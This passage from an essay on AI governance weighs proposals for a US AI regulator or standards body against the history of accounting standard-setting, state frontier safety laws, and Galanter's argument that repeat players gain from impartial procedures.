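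In *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act*, Reed Hundt, another former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, calls for an expert agency that would report to Congress, the president and the American people. That looks more democratic, but Gadinis (2026) points out in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could fire a regulator who blocked a friend's model or approved an enemy's. An industry body has the same problem if the agency supervising it answers to the president.

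Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the way accountants set standards. In 1973 the profession's own organizations founded an international standards committee, which he describes as a club for its first quarter century. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. The regulators come from several countries, so no single president can control the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

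This history shows that standards set by an industry can later become independent of it. The change took 28 years and came only when a government agency withheld something the accountants wanted. Independent standards are also not enough on their own. The United States had an independent accounting board when Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts, but sound standards did not protect investors from a compromised auditor.

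Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, try to address both problems by dividing the work. They would keep AI companies' money from influencing the definition of "safe" or "tested". Labs could pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Labs would commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Companies now decide release by release whether to admit evaluators. This is the best of the proposals on who pays, though "non-industry" money would need a strict definition, since some philanthropists who fund AI safety work also have large investments in AI companies.

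Voters cannot remove an independent board, so Waldron would have reason to object if its experts decided how much risk the public must bear. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting the acceptable level of risk itself and asking the experts only how to measure whether a model exceeds it.

State laws leave more of these decisions to elected legislators and fit Hayek's argument for experiment. By August 2026 three states had frontier safety laws, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). If one state required outside testing and another required only disclosure, people could compare the results. The comparison would be rough, because a company that sells one model nationwide will usually follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A weak state law could also let a dangerous model harm people in other states. ARI wants the federal government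 to hold each developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. A federal minimum that states could exceed would preserve some of the experiment and limit the harm from the weakest state law.

### Do fair procedures spread power?

Amodei used the courts as an example of how fair institutions spread power. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained how even impartial courts can favor people who use them often. A landlord or insurer that goes to court every week knows the procedures and the officials. It can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one, while a tenant who appears once cares only about winning that case.

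A leading AI lab would appear before a standards body at every release, while a parents' group might manage only one hearing. Even if the body gave both the same speaking time and applied the same rules of evidence, the lab would still bring the data, the engineers and a position worked out over years. Gondwe finds the same problem in Google's support for letting website owners opt out of AI training. A large media company has the lawyers and engineers to use that right, but a freelance journalist may never learn that a developer has used her work.

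Amodei compared courts with mob justice, not with a world where everyone has equal power, and that comparison still supports his argument. Without formal procedures, influence depends even more on whom people know. Constantin reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called President Trump in August to raise concerns about a national AI regulator. There is no evidence that the call changed policy, and the White House was already considering an industry-run body in July. But few parents' groups could have made that call, and a public hearing would at least have let others hear and answer Zuckerberg's argument.

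So formal fairness spreads some power, but much less than Amodei suggests unless the institution also gives weaker parties money and information. Gondwe suggests a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving to the companies they oversee. He says lawmakers should not dismiss Google's plan just because it comes from Google, and his changes would improve such a body no matter who proposed it. Nguyen and colleagues would add seats for public-interest organizations and allied governments. Those seats would also help if other countries automatically accept models approved in the United States, as Google hopes, because the standard would otherwise bind people who had no part in setting it.

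Expertise is harder to redistribute than money or seats on a standards board. Nguyen and colleagues note that the people who can test frontier models increasingly work for the companies that build them. They propose scholarships in return for public service, stable careers in evaluation, and rules on conflicts of interest. Training people this way would take years. Until then, even a board on which public members outnumbered industry could still have to rely on the labs to explain test results.
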